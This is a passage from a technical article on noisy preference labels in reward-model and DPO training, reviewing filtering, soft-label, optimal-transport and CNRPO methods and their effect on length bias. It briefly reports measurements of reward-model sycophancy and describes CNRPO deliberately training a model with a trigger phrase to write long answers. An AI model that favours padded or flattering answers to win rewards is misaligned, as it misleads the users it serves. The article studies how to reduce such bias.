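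The tenth of pairs with the strongest preferences was not the most useful either. When a model was trained only on these pairs, its training loss quickly fell to nearly zero, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model learning surface patterns. Smoothing the labels improved the model's accuracy. The study measured accuracy and GPT-4's preferences but did not test which surface patterns the models had learned.

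### How filtering can add weight on length

Filtering preference data by a model's predictions can arguably make reliance on length worse. If the model already favors long answers, the pairs where its prediction conflicts with the label will include many in which the shorter answer was correctly labeled as better. Dropping those pairs removes the evidence that longer answers aren't always better.

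The linear model shows how this could happen even with perfect labels. In the earlier example with careful raters and a correlation of 0.5 between quality and length, length starts with half the weight of quality. If a developer stops training at that point and drops every pair where the model's ranking contradicts the label, this removes 10.6% of the pairs. All of the removed pairs are correctly labeled, and the shorter answer is better in each. Full training on the remaining pairs then gives weights of about 0.70 on quality and 0.15 on length, instead of 0.80 and 0.

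Filtering does less harm when the model relies on length only as much as its labels do. In the earlier case, where 20% of labels go to the longer answer, dropping every pair whose label differs from the fully trained model's prediction cuts wrong labels from 10% of the data to 1.8%. It also removes 6% of the pairs in which the label was right and the shorter answer won. The ratio of length to quality first drops from 0.25 to 0.19 in the linear approximation. But every remaining label now matches the old model's prediction, so exact training that ran long enough would return to that model's ratio of 0.25, and the much cleaner labels would bring little or no lasting reduction in length bias.

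Flipping the contradicted labels gives a similar result. The share of wrong labels falls only to 7.8%, because some flips make a correct label wrong. The weights rise from (0.64, 0.16) to (0.77, 0.19), but their ratio stays the same.

A direct test would compare reliance on length before and after filtering. The nearest evidence comes from later work by the same group. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, turn preference strength $m$ into a soft label $\sigma(m)$. If $d$ is the new reward model's score for the labeled winner minus its score for the loser, the loss is

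$$-\sigma(m)\log\sigma(d) - \big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\log\sigma(-d)$$

The soft label for the pair about studying is 0.003, which nearly reverses the rater's label, while a pair with no clear preference gets a soft label near 0.5. The loss is lowest when $d = m$, so the new model learns to match the average prediction of the ten old ones. The rater's label affects the new model only through its influence on those ten. In the linear case, the new model's weights would be the average of theirs, including the weight on length.

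The method raised the score on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, from 5.82 to 6.32 out of 10. On Arena-Hard, a harder set, it won 55.3% of comparisons with a model tuned in the ordinary way. The average answer on Arena-Hard also grew from 338 tokens with ordinary training to 364 with flipped labels and 386 with soft labels. The methods may have increased reliance on length, or better answers may have needed more words. The study did not test the reward models on pairs that differ only in length.

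In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead kept the pairs with the largest score differences according to an initial reward model, whether or not it agreed with the label. This filter removed pairs with similar scores but kept those where the model confidently contradicted the label. For Llama-2-7B, training the reward model on 60% of Anthropic's data raised the tuned model's GPT-4 win rate from 80.1% to 89.8%, the best result among the several proportions they tried.

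This filter could also strengthen a preference for length, because Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models were most confident on pairs in which the longer answer won. Lin and colleagues measured sycophancy but not length. The results varied with the share of data they kept, but overall the filtered reward models were no more sycophantic than the original, and perhaps slightly less. Performance fell when they kept less than about half of the data, and they suspect this was because the reward model had learned an oversimplified preference.

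### Estimated noise rates

Filtering requires some idea of how many labels to remove. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated this for five public datasets with Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's confident predictions:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
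| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| Anthropic helpful-harmless | People | 39.0% |
| SHP (Reddit votes) | People | 47.8% |

The two high figures are probably not rates of wrong labels. The method labels each answer separately, and the 321,600 samples from Anthropic's data are twice its 160,800 training pairs. But a mediocre answer can beat a worse one and lose to a better one without either rater making a mistake, and such labels are hard for a classifier to predict from one answer alone.

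A 39% rate of random errors in the pairs is also hard to reconcile with reward models' accuracy. At that rate, even a perfect model would match only 61% of the labels, but Wang and colleagues' reward models matched about 70%. The error rate could be that high only if many of the errors were predictable, as they would be if raters shared a bias.

Other estimates for the same dataset vary widely because they measure different things. Robust DPO worked best with an assumed error rate of 10%, the ten reward models contradicted about 25% of the labels, and Anthropic's researchers disagreed with its crowdworkers on about 37% of comparisons.

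Low figures don't prove the labels are good either. If GPT-4 consistently gave longer answers higher scores in UltraFeedback, a classifier could learn that pattern, and Cleanlab would not flag the resulting labels.

### Leaving out labels that differ from their neighbors

Pan and colleagues propose a method, SelectiveRM, for errors that are more likely on some answers than on others. They use optimal transport, a mathematical way to match two collections at the lowest total cost. An existing reward model first turns each prompt and answer into a vector $v_i$. A small network then predicts a score $\hat r_j$ for every answer, and the cost of matching label $r_i$ to prediction $\hat r_j$ is

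$$C_{ij} = \lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the label is from the prediction. A match has a low penalty if the two answers are similar and the label fits the prediction. The method matches only a share $\kappa$ of the labels and leaves out those with the highest penalties, typically labels that conflict with the predictions for all similar answers. The network then trains on the matched labels, and the process repeats. The researchers set $\kappa$ to one minus Cleanlab's estimate of the noise rate.

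With 20% of labels flipped, the method reduced the mean squared prediction error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best competing method came close, at 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. Pan and colleagues also tuned Qwen2.5-7B with the resulting reward models and had DeepSeek-V3 judge the tuned model's replies to harmful requests. On HarmBench, the share of safe replies rose from 72.7% to 74.5%.

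They did not measure reliance on length or formatting. They designed the method for errors that depend on the answer, but the error rates they describe for their tests depend at most on whether the true label is positive or negative. In effect, they tested how well the method removes random errors.

The method may not work for errors that correlate with answer length. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on correct labels being more consistent with their surroundings than wrong ones. If raters consistently overrate long answers and the vectors reflect length, a wrong label on one long answer will agree with the labels on nearby long answers. The method would then match the wrong label easily, but a careful rater's lower score for one of those answers could be hard to match and drop out.

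### Teaching the model the bias first

Afzali and colleagues' own method, CNRPO, treats a preference for length as noise that the developer can specify in advance. The developer starts with a small auxiliary dataset in which the bias is especially strong. For length, the researchers built a dataset in which 40–50% of the pairs had very large length differences, and the longer answer in those pairs was always labeled as preferred. They trained the model on this dataset with a trigger phrase in every prompt, so that it learned to write long answers when the phrase was present.

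In the main training stage, the model with the trigger stands in for a biased rater. For each pair, let $g$ be the log-probability that the current model gives the winner minus the one it gives the loser. Let $g_{\text{ref}}$ be the same difference for the starting model and $g_t$ for the current model with the trigger phrase. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\gamma\,g - \beta\,g_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,g_t\big)$$

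Training holds $g_t$ fixed at each update. Like BA-DPO's bias term, the last term gives a pair less weight when the bias already explains its label, but CNRPO learns to recognize the bias from examples instead of using a yes-or-no feature.

Afzali and colleagues measured answer length. With 30% biased pairs, CNRPO's answers averaged 363 tokens and DPO's averaged 407. With 50%, the averages were 352 and 418. CNRPO's win rates, 48.9% and 46.2%, were higher than DPO's but lower than robust DPO's. When the data contained both harmful and length-biased labels, CNRPO had the shortest answers and the lowest harmfulness score of the five methods tested. The researchers did not test sycophancy, and length was the only feature of style they measured, so the correction could have made the model rely on another cue without the tests showing it.

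The test favored the method because the researchers built the auxiliary pairs the same way as the biased pairs in the training data. Real raters' preference for length may be subtler. CNRPO also used $\gamma = 0.2$ where DPO used 0.5, so the bias term was not the only difference between them.

The supporting theory assumes that the trigger changes length and hardly anything else. A model that has learned to write longer answers will probably also include more detail, so moving away from its behavior could discourage useful detail along with padding. As with BA-DPO, the developer has to decide how much of the raters' preference for length was a mistake, here by choosing $\alpha$.
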